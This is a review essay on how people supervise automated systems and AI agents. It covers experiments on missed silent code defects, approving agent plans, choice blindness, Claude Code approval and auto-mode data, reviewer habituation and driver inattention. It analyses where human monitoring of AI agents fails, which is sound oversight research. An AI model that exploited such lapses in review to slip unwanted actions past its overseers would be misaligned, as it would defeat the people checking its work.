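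The defects also varied in difficulty, from one that 8% of participants fixed to one that 75% fixed. The difference remained significant when the researchers adjusted for difficulty (p = 0.02), but 11 tasks provide little data for that adjustment.

The second round also lacked a comparison group of people who had never seen their agent fail, because every participant saw a failure in the first round.

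Participants improved more clearly after they got feedback halfway through, when the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Unlike a visible failure, this feedback revealed errors that people had missed. Practice and suspicion of the experiment may each explain part of the improvement. One participant had been sure of all three solutions, learned that one had failed, and concluded that there might be "a trap in the questions". People who use a delegate outside an experiment have no experimenter to suspect, and they seldom get a list of the errors they overlooked.

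The feedback barely changed people's confidence, which averaged 4.17 out of 5 on silent-defect tasks in the first round and 4.09 in the second. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught the defect. But finding a defect probably makes people feel thorough, so the ratings may partly reflect the outcome.

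Dissanayake and colleagues also looked for behavioural and physical signs of poor checking. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, and they went without typing for 62% of the time in the tasks they fixed, compared with 43% in the others. Some of the extra minutes must have gone into repairing the defect, so the five-minute difference overstates how much longer they spent looking for it. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish caught defects from missed ones, and eye movements gave no reliable sign either.

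Knowing Python seemed to help participants fix the silent defects, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

### Approving plans and payments

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested an agent on six everyday tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a TV repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent used GPT-3.5, which is now an old model. It wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, acting only in a simulation.

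The researchers divided 248 people into four groups. One group could edit the plan, one had to approve or correct each action, one did both and one did neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan and, later, the result. The plans for the first three tasks were flawed, and those for the other three were correct.

Between 79% and 97% of people who could not edit the plans trusted each flawed one. These figures overstate the misplaced trust, because a flawed plan could still work. With no human involvement, the agent paid the credit card correctly 78% of the time despite the flaw in its plan. The currency task is a fairer test because the agent failed it every time unless someone changed the plan. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan combined them into one step and the agent made only one. About half of the people who could not change the plan still trusted the result.

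Approving each action helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Approval raised the share of correct trips from 6% to 23%, but more than three quarters of the people who could stop the agent when it went wrong still ended up with the wrong trip. Participants had to check the agent's proposal against a request that listed seven attractions or activities, exact departure and return times, a fixed day for one visit and a limit on hotel prices.

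They were also checking somebody else's wishes. A person who really wanted to see the deer in Nara on October 4 would be more likely to notice that the visit was missing. But real users rarely write their wishes down so completely, and may not remember all of them when an approval prompt appears.

As with the recruiters, people's corrections sometimes did harm. Editing made all three correct plans worse on average, and the success rate for setting alarms fell from around 92% to around 79%. Flight booking succeeded 98% of the time with no involvement and 91% when people approved each action, although that difference could be due to chance. Across all six tasks, no form of involvement clearly improved the results, even though 114 of the 124 people who could correct the agent's actions did so at least once.

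People who were generally inclined to trust automation were slightly worse at judging whether the agent had succeeded (a correlation of −0.17). PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes a similar result in puzzle experiments, where people with more trust in technology accepted more of an AI assistant's faulty suggestions. Some people, then, trust an AI system before they have seen how well it performs.

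### Watching an agent shop and browse

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, had 22 people do eight web tasks themselves and oversee OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others. Each of the 16 websites contained a dark pattern, a design that manipulates visitors, such as an already ticked box that shares their data or an extra item in the shopping cart. Participants watched recordings of the agent and could approve what it did by letting the recording play on, or reject it by skipping the task.

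In ten of the tasks, people avoided the dark pattern more often when overseeing the agent. With ticked boxes, for example, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. People avoided it less often in two tasks, and in the other four everyone avoided it in both conditions. The researchers count 14 tasks as improved, which seems to include the ties. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's result changes these percentages by around nine points.

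This comparison is between a person alone and a person with an agent, so it does not show how much the person contributed. The researchers had already tested Operator by itself. It avoided the dark pattern in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Overseen runs had their lowest avoidance rates in those five tasks, at 25%, 33%, 50%, 80% and 82%. In the other 11, the rate was at least 90%. It looks as though the agent was mostly responsible for avoiding the dark patterns in tasks it could manage alone, and people often approved the wrong thing when it needed their judgement.

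Participants mainly avoided trouble by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping past the terms and conditions. They often avoided the dark pattern this way without recognising it. They also lost nothing by stopping, because skipping a recording didn't leave them without a purchase. A user who wants the detergent today might be slower to stop the agent.

Overseeing the agent also narrowed what people looked at. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the overseen tasks, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. Several had looked only at the product the agent picked. One said the agent "clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones". Another accepted its choice of trash bags, then returned to the website and saw that the bags might be too small. Choosing a good product that doesn't suit the buyer may be the more common kind of error for a personal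 delegate. A confirmation that shows only the chosen item does little to help the user notice such an error.

Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent had chosen something, and some assumed that it had picked the cheapest. An obvious remedy is to show them why. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. Participants who saw a long record of the agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then built a display that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. The faster display is still useful because more checks are worth doing when each takes less time. The added confidence is a risk if it leads people to stop looking sooner.

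### Designs that can show review decay

To show that a good record makes people check an AI less carefully, an experimenter has to vary the record and compare how people handle the same error. Most of these experiments did not vary the record. The table lists the relevant features of each.

| Experiment | Outputs with a flaw or trap | Did reliability differ between people? | Did it measure change over time? |
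|---|---|---|---|
| Dell'Acqua | About 1%, 15% or 25% | Yes | First half against second half |
| Biro and colleagues | 4 of 18 drafts | No | No |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 4 of 6 solutions | No | Between tasks and between rounds |
| He and colleagues | 3 of 6 plans | No | No |
| Tang and colleagues | A trap on all 16 websites | No | No |

The studies of doctors, plans and websites show that people approve many errors even when they are looking at the output. They can't show whether an AI's good record makes this worse. The coding experiment can show only short-term changes.

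Only the recruiter experiment varied the AI's reliability, and the recruiters had little chance to learn how accurate the AI was. They got feedback on only the eight practice recommendations, of which the 85% accurate AI would get about 1.2 wrong and the 75% accurate AI about 2. The groups differed mainly in what the instructions had led them to expect, so the experiment is a better test of how people respond to what they are told about an AI's reliability than to what they see of it.

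Recruiters with the 75% AI cut their time per application from about 33 seconds in the first half to 28 in the second, while those with the 85% AI went from about 19.5 to 18. The drop was larger among the people who had been checking the most, perhaps because they were tired or had become quicker at the task. Their accuracy did not fall, and the overall pattern does not fit a simple decay in checking over time.

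A better test would give people a delegate for their own shopping and randomly assign each delegate an error rate, such as 1% or 10%. After several weeks, the experimenter would plant the same error in everyone's orders and record whether they opened the confirmation and whether they objected. This would measure how often people review orders separately from how often they detect errors. The experimenter could also plant the error in the fifth order for some people and the fiftieth for others, to test whether the length of the delegate's record matters as well as its accuracy.

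The planted error would have to be wrong for that particular person, so the experimenter would need to ask about their preferences beforehand. The experimenter would also need about 97 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% in the share who catch the error, at the usual 5% significance level.

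## Experiments on noticing a choice that was not one's own

A user can check a delegate's choice only against their own preference, whereas a pilot who doubts an altimeter can compare it with a second instrument. The user's preference may be vague or half remembered. For example, someone who liked a blackcurrant jam in March may not be sure in June which brand it was.

Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden have tested how well people make this comparison by secretly replacing what someone chose with what they had rejected. They call the failure to notice such a swap choice blindness.

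### Faces, jam and moral opinions

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) ran the first of these experiments, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Three of these times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Most people explained the choice they had not made with as much detail and certainty as their real choices. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% thought they would notice a swap like this if someone tried it.

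Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, tried the trick in a supermarket. They had 180 shoppers taste two jams and smell two teas without seeing the labels, then sample their favourite of each pair again and explain why they preferred it. For either the jam or the tea, the experimenters had secretly turned over a double-ended jar, so the second sample came from the product the shopper had rejected.

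*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) describes an experiment in which 160 people in a park rated 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). The researchers then used a hidden slip of paper to reverse the meaning of two statements without changing the ratings. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden from monitoring e-mail on a large scale now appeared to agree that they should be allowed to. When people read these answers aloud, those who noticed a reversal usually thought they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. But 69% missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of an opinion they had just given.

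The experiment closest to checking an AI's work is in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026). Fifty people each chose the better of two AI answers 20 times. After four of these choices, the next page showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen, with a request to justify it.

| What the experimenters swapped | People | Swaps noticed at once | Swaps noticed by any measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 120 | 13% | At most 26% |
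| Jam | 180 | 14% | 33% |
| Tea | The same 180 | 14% | 32% |
| Moral opinions | 160 | 41% | 47% |
| AI answers | 50 | 9% | Not reported |

With an AI delegate, it matters most how often people immediately notice a choice that wasn't their own, because a user who realises later that something was odd may be too late to cancel.

### What counts as noticing

These percentages depend a lot on how the researchers counted detections. In the face experiment, they asked increasingly pointed questions afterwards, then explained the trick and asked whether people had noticed it. If they had stopped after asking whether anything seemed odd, they would have recorded only one detection beyond those made at the time. In the shop, more than a third of the detections were remarks that the second sample tasted or smelled different, for example stronger or sweeter. Those shoppers had sensed a difference but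 hadn't realised they had the wrong product.

Wu used a stricter rule, counting a swap as noticed only if the participant said that the answer on the page was not the one they had picked. Criticising the answer was not enough. Eleven people objected to at least one swap. Nine others objected to none but described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards, which suggests that some people had noticed and kept quiet.

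The psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard raised this possibility in 2006. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested it in two computer experiments, without sleight of hand, on 64 people in total. The researchers measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened when people saw the wrong picture, whether or not they reported it, and people also failed to report swaps they had noticed. The researchers concluded that people detected the swaps but were reluctant to report them.

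That conclusion seems too strong. A person's pupils may react to an unexpected picture before the person works out what is wrong, or even if they never do. In the first experiment, only 11 people provided pupil data for swaps that they reported neither at the time nor afterwards.

Hall and colleagues had already answered the politeness objection in the supermarket study. Shoppers are used to a second taste seeming different, so they had little reason to feel awkward about mentioning it. The researchers also revealed the trick before asking the final question, which should have tempted people to claim they had noticed, but many were astonished. Shoppers who missed the swap were as confident in their choice as those who got the right product. Politeness is an even less likely explanation for the people who argued against their own moral opinions, since they could have blamed a slip of the pen.

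Probably some participants noticed but said nothing, while many others did not notice. If so, these experiments underestimate how often a delegate's user would object, because objecting to an app embarrasses nobody. A user may also notice the wrong jam and decide it is good enough, but it is then no longer an error, because they have knowingly accepted it.

People may also miss a swap because they have forgotten what they chose. In *From change blindness to choice blindness* (Johansson, Hall and Sikström, 2008), participants often remembered the swapped picture as their own choice when tested later. But some memory of the original choice remains. A few people in the face experiment gave reasons that fitted only the face they had picked, and some of Wu's participants did the same with AI answers.

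The swap can also change what people want. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) cites evidence that people come to like the rejected option more after receiving it as their choice. A user who doesn't notice the wrong coffee might therefore be content with it next time.

### What makes people notice more

Shoppers noticed more swaps when the two products were very different, but they still caught fewer than half of the swaps between cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, or between tea that smelled of mango and tea that smelled of aniseed. Similarity made no difference with the faces, but Grassi and colleagues found that it had a large effect with their pictures.

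Strong preferences also help people notice a change, though less than one might expect. People caught more reversals of moral opinions that they held strongly, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of opinions they had rated 1 or 9, the ends of the scale. The effect of strength is hard to separate from the size of the change, because reversing a 9 turns it into a 1, while reversing a 6 only turns it into a 4. Shoppers had a clearer favourite in the jam swaps they noticed than in those they missed, but there was no such difference for tea.

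There is only weak evidence on whether people notice more swaps when more is at stake. Half of the shoppers expected to take home the product they chose, which should have made them more careful. It made no difference with jam, and with tea they noticed only 20% of the swaps, compared with 46% among shoppers who expected no gift. Hall and colleagues suspect that some of those without a gift claimed to have noticed when they had not. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014) also found that making the choice more personal did not help participants notice. But a free jar of jam is a small incentive, and Hall and colleagues accept that people would notice a swap in a choice as important as whom to marry. These experiments don't show whether people would notice if they were given the wrong $2,000 holiday.

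People also noticed more swapped faces when they had unlimited time to choose. The largest difference came from a special interview about the choice. In a 2013 study by Petitmengin and colleagues, people detected 80% of swaps with the interview and 33% without it.

*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment most relevant to a trusted delegate. Seventy-seven students chose between faces on a computer, which showed them the face they had not chosen in the 7th, 10th and 14th of 15 trials. They could report this by pressing a button marked "I chose the other card". After the eighth trial, two of the three groups saw a fake Windows error, and an actor posing as a researcher came to fix it. He seemed competent to one group and incompetent to the other.

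| Group | First swap (before the error) | Second swap | Third swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetent researcher | 11% | 44% | 30% |
| Competent researcher | 15% | 11% | 15% |
| No error | 13% | 13% | 29% |

Doubts about the researcher made students much more likely to report the next swap. Every group pressed the button in fewer than 5% of the trials without a swap, so the students were not simply complaining about everything. The differences at the third swap could easily be due to chance, partly because the group that had seen no error had improved by then.

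It is less clear whether the students looked harder or felt freer to object. They could easily blame the wrong face on an incompetent researcher, so those who would have noticed it anyway may have been more willing to say so.

### Text that is nearly right

Unlike a swapped option, an AI's draft can be mostly what the user meant and slightly wrong. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 people in the UK to write a paragraph on each of three political questions. An AI wrote its own version of each paragraph, based on the person's rating of the issue, their notes or their finished paragraph. The writers then had to edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion.

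Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI's version to their own 63% of the time. Readers who did not know which paragraphs involved AI rated the opinions in those paragraphs 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and the writers 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme.

The writers may not have noticed the change, or they may have tolerated it because the AI wrote more clearly. In a follow-up with 669 writers, warnings that AI tends to exaggerate people's opinions had no reliable effect on how often they edited or preferred its text. The researchers take this as evidence that ignorance of the risk does not explain the preference. But a general warning doesn't identify which sentences exaggerate. The 4.5-point shift is also an average over thousands of ratings, and someone reading a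 single paragraph might not notice it.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that language models significantly altered the meaning of people's writing even when told to make minimal edits.

### Remembering who had the idea

To recognise a delegate's error later, a user may need to remember whether they asked for the item themselves. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested a similar kind of memory in *The AI Memory Gap*. They had 184 people come up with five solutions to each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and write a sentence about each, using a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, the participants saw the sentences again and had to say where each idea and its wording had come from.

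| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92% | 92% |
| AI | Person | 38% | 79% |
| Person | AI | 64% | 80% |
| AI | AI | 79% | 89% |

When people had written up an AI's idea in their own words, they usually remembered the idea as theirs. They were right about whose idea it was only 38% of the time, and guessing would have been right half the time, so the mistake was systematic. They were about as confident in these answers (80 out of 100) as in their answers about ideas they had handed over to the AI entirely (79).

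People also claimed some work that neither they nor the chatbot had done. They said they remembered working on 39% of the unfamiliar sentences about problems they had seen before, even though the researchers had included a proper name to make those sentences distinctive.

Similarly, if a delegate suggests a new detergent and the user types it into the shopping list, the user may later remember it as their own idea. If the detergent was bad, they would then blame themselves and think the delegate more reliable than it is. The experiment did not test this, and people may remember their household shopping better than 40 ideas they produced for a researcher.

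### When the delegate is nearly right

The detection rate in the formula for uncaught errors therefore varies from error to error. In the earlier signal-detection example, the wrong grocery lines gave an average impression of wrongness of 3, and the user caught 84% of them. If the wrong lines were closer to what the user wanted and averaged only 1, the user would catch 16% with the same criterion.

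A wrong choice that closely resembles the right one often does little harm, as when someone gets the wrong jam but can't taste the difference. Such errors are more harmful when the small difference matters, as when someone who needs lactose-free milk gets ordinary milk.

The detection rate for such errors could be higher or lower than 10% or 15%, so neither figure is a good estimate. The participants had no reason to expect a swap, and Johansson and colleagues had "no doubt" that most would have spotted the switched faces immediately if told to look for them. Users who see an approval prompt are at least invited to look. A real order also names its products, while the shoppers tasted jam without labels. But the participants had made their choice moments earlier, after seeing or tasting both options, whereas a delegate's user may have formed the preference months ago and never have seen the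 alternatives.

None of these experiments included a delegate with a long record of success. The competent researcher is the nearest equivalent, and he had only about three minutes to make an impression. Students who met him noticed about the same share of the next swaps as students who had met nobody (11% against 13%), but trust could hardly have lowered rates that were already so low. People can evidently overlook a substitution by someone with no record, but these experiments can't show how much worse they would do after a delegate had placed correct orders for a year.

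## Records of how people supervise systems in everyday use

Most of the experiments lasted no more than a few hours, and the participants knew someone was studying them. Logs from software, cars and payment systems cover weeks or years of ordinary use, so they are better for detecting a slow decline in checking. But they record what people did and seldom which errors people missed.

### Coding agents

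Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file, unless the user switched on automatic approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on logs from people who had signed up since September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

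Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. New users broke in on about 5% of turns, and more experienced ones on about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.)

Anthropic interprets the drop in manual approvals as a change of strategy. A new user who approves each action beforehand rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users review actions as they happen instead of beforehand, so review has fallen less than manual approvals have.

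In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi are more pessimistic, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans and actions faster than anyone can read them, so users rely on shortcuts, such as taking a fluent explanation as a sign that the work is right. Because the agent does the work, users also get less practice in the skills they need to judge that work. Developers may then train the agent on careless approvals as if they were evidence of success, which would reward confident summaries that are easy to skim.

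Mitchell and her co-authors respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as it goes. That is a good reason to think supervising an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people get worse at it with experience. Their position paper has no new data on use.

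The two views lead to different predictions about an experienced user who no longer approves individual actions. A user who has only changed strategy should still catch a serious error, though at a later stage, while one whose ability to supervise has declined should miss it at every stage. Anthropic's logs aren't enough to tell which view is right, because nobody knows which of the agent's actions were errors.

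Interruptions are also a poor measure of how many errors users catch. Anthropic had Claude, its AI model, classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, and only some of these interruptions would have followed a mistake by the agent. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

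The interruption rate could rise without anyone becoming more watchful, because a user who approves each action can stop the agent by rejecting a prompt, while a user on automatic approval has to interrupt. Suppose the share of turns on automatic approval grew from 20% to 40% and people's habits in each mode stayed the same. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9%, people would have to interrupt 1% of turns with manual approval and 21% with automatic approval. That gap seems too large for the shift to automatic approval to be the whole explanation. Anthropic also mentions the possibility that experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

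### Who reaches 750 sessions

The rise in automatic approval may also partly reflect differences between users rather than changing habits. The figures for first sessions include everyone who signed up, but only very heavy users could have reached 750 sessions in the five months or so that the data covered, and they may have liked automatic approval from the start. For example, suppose one user in ten becomes a heavy user and consistently approves automatically in 40% of sessions, while the others do so in 18%. The average would rise from about 20% among new users to 40% at 750 sessions without anyone changing their habits.

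The default setting biases the figures in the same direction. Everyone began with manual approval, including people who would have preferred automatic approval from the first day, so users had more room to move towards automatic approval than away from it. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the shift may reflect people adjusting the product to their preferences.

Anthropic has since made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, starting on 14 August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, an automated classifier checks risky actions in place of the user. A change like this can sharply reduce the number of manual approvals within days, whatever users think of the agent.

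People can also reasonably intervene less when an agent improves. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. That drop is roughly consistent with the checking rule e > k/(dL), although we can't tell from these figures whether staff cut back by the right amount.

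### What an approval rate leaves out

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and by August 2026 the rate had risen to 97%. Anthropic sees such high rates as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them.

People may well check an agent less when it is usually right, but the approval rate can't show whether they do. If an agent asks for approval 1,000 times and the user rejects all 70 unwanted actions, the approval rate is 93%. If 140 of the actions are unwanted and the user rejects only half of them, the rate is still 93%, but 70 unwanted actions go through.

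The increase from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. The agent may have improved, or users may have become less careful. The group of people answering prompts may also have changed, because many users had begun avoiding the prompts. By June 2026, 62% of users had bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at least once, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

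Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of the prompts for single actions, so they don't approve everything by reflex. The difference is weak evidence that they read the prompts less closely, because a plan contains more to disagree with and rejecting it may just be how people ask for a revision.

Anthropic ran an experiment to find out how many bad actions people approve. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The classifier in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

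The testers also got worse during a session, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This comes closer to demonstrating review decay than anything in the usage logs, because it measures the detection rate directly and relates it to how many prompts a person has already answered.

Anthropic's study leaves several questions open. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so a wrong approval had little consequence for them. Anthropic does not say whether it assigned the position of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who clicked faster all along. A fall within one session could also come from tiredness or habit rather than growing trust, and one session can't establish what happens over months. Anthropic also had an interest in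 the result, since it published the study to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own classifier.

Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. Flagged sessions are not typical, however, and because people chose which mode to use, the two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work.

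### Reviewers of AI-written code

Open-source software projects keep a public record of who approved what, so researchers can follow the same person for months. Developers propose a change in a "pull request", and a reviewer approves it, asks for changes or only comments. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

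Reviewers approved 27.9% of the time in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% of the time in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% stayed the same.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the likeliest explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most. They argue that people who had merely learned to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected the code as thoroughly as before. But a reviewer who inspects every line and finds nothing wrong also has less to comment on, so better code would produce the same pattern.

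The researchers had no measure of code quality, and they say that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. All the main agents received updates during 2025. The proposed changes did not get smaller, so reviewers did not have an easier job for that reason, but the size of a change does not show whether it is good.

In January 2025, reviewers in the same projects approved 30.7% of the agents' pull requests and 37.8% of those from human programmers. By June, approval of human work had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the figure for agents. So reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. But we would also expect this if the agents were improving faster than the people.

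The median time between a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Pull requests probably spent most of this time in a queue, and a growing backlog gives reviewers another reason to skim. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they gave up on an agent's logs because they were short of time and had too much information. A user who delegates more and more work could check each action less for the same reasons, even if they trusted the delegate no more than before.

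### Drivers in partly automated cars

Researchers who study driving can see what people do when they stop monitoring a system. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 for four weeks and filmed them. The car had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance, and Pilot Assist, which also steers to keep the car in its lane. Drivers using Pilot Assist must still watch the road and hold the wheel. The longer the volunteers used it, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone. With cruise control alone, they were no more disengaged than when driving without either system.

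Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (*Rinse and repeat*, 2024) reanalysed the data from those ten drivers (group A) and added two later groups. The table shows how much of their time on highways and similar roads the drivers spent on tasks that need the eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
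|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Drivers in groups A and B were more careful with Pilot Assist than without it at first, but about three times as distracted with it two weeks later. Review decay would produce this pattern, but the last column shows that the result depends on little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for about 36 minutes in the second fortnight, so its 24.7% amounts to roughly nine minutes of distraction among ten people. Group A's increase on this measure was not statistically significant.

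The mix of drivers using Pilot Assist may also have changed. All three groups used it less in the second fortnight, and the researchers suspect that some drivers tried it cautiously and then stopped using it. If the cautious drivers quit and the relaxed ones continued, average distraction would rise even if no individual became more distracted.

Group C was highly distracted from the beginning and hardly changed. The researchers had recruited these drivers for the amount of highway driving they did, Volvo had updated the software by then, and the training emphasised the system's benefits, whereas the earlier groups had heard more about its limits. Reagan and colleagues can't separate these explanations. If the training mattered, the drivers resembled Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who seem to have responded to what they were told in the instructions about the AI's accuracy.

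Other studies have looked at how drivers behave around the moment they turn automation on or off. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* describes 16 Tesla owners using Autopilot, a system similar to Pilot Assist. As soon as they engaged it, they looked down and towards the central screen more often, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, analysed glances around 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off. According to a summary in *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022), glances away from the road were on average 0.3 seconds longer with Autopilot than in manual driving, and the share lasting more than two seconds was about five times as large.

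An immediate change can't come from successes built up during that trip. But these drivers owned their cars, so they may have formed the habit on earlier trips. Drivers may also switch Autopilot on because they already want to do something else, such as read a message.

### Answering the reminder

Partly automated cars check whether the driver is paying attention, and drivers learn how to satisfy the check. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2024) describes a study in which 14 people new to Autopilot drove a Tesla for a month. When the car did not detect their hands on the wheel, it showed a reminder, which they could dismiss by nudging the wheel. If they did nothing, the warnings escalated until the car slowed to a stop and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

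Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. The drivers had become quicker at answering reminders, but no better at watching the road. Cameras showed that, around the reminders, they looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more than before. The fall in escalations alone could therefore be mistaken for a sign that they had become more attentive.

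The drivers got 3,858 warnings in a little over 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles. About half were unnecessary because the drivers already had a hand on the wheel. People could likewise learn to answer approval prompts without looking if the prompts usually concern harmless actions.

None of these studies measured how many hazards the drivers missed. Crash data come closer, and IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash and insurance records that partial automation prevents collisions. The help with steering and the extra distraction may roughly cancel out, or the systems may do little to prevent the kinds of crash that happen. Since either explanation is possible, we can't tell from crash records how much harm the distraction does.

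### Automatic payments

Automatic payments are the closest long-running parallel to a delegate that buys things. The customer approves the arrangement once, and the money goes out every month without anyone having to look at the amount. Economists have used years of billing records to study how this affects people's attention.

In *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects* (2015), Steven Sexton examined the records of an electricity company in South Carolina. Customers had signed up for automatic payment at different times, so he could compare changes in their electricity use with changes among customers who had not signed up. Automatic payment raised household use by about 4% and business use by up to 8.1%, probably because people who no longer had to look at a bill before paying it paid less attention to how much electricity they used.

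The main rival explanation is that something else changed at about the time a household stopped paying its bills by hand. A new baby, for example, could make a family both too busy to pay by hand and more likely to run the air conditioning. Comparing each household with its own past removes lasting differences, such as the size of the house, but not changes like this. The extra electricity was also not an error in the ordinary sense, because the company billed it correctly, though customers would presumably have chosen not to use some of it if they had kept the cost in mind.

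Amy Finkelstein's *E-ZTax* (2009) is about road tolls. In her survey of Massachusetts drivers, 62% of those who had paid electronically said they did not know how much they had paid, compared with 2% of those who had paid cash. She also collected decades of toll records from more than a hundred US roads, bridges and tunnels, which had introduced electronic payment in different years. Once the share of tolls paid electronically had levelled off at about 60%, tolls were 20% to 40% higher than they would have been without electronic payment.

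An operator might have introduced electronic tolls as part of an expensive upgrade and raised prices to pay for it. Drivers might also have been willing to pay more because they no longer had to queue. But Finkelstein found two further patterns that fit inattention better than either explanation. After the switch to electronic tolls, traffic responded less to toll increases, and the timing of increases depended less on elections, as if officials had less to fear from voters.

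Here the people who set the price responded to the loss of attention. The error rate and the review rate are separate quantities in the formula for uncaught errors, but in a market, less review can lead to more errors. A shop that knows customers' delegates reorder without anyone looking at the price has a reason to raise it. Review decay could then cause more unwanted purchases, as well as let through those that would have happened anyway.

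*Selling Subscriptions*, a 2023 working paper by Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney, uses data from a large payment card network. A subscription normally renews unless the customer cancels it. But when a bank replaces a customer's card, the old number stops working, and the subscription often ends that month unless the customer enters the new one.

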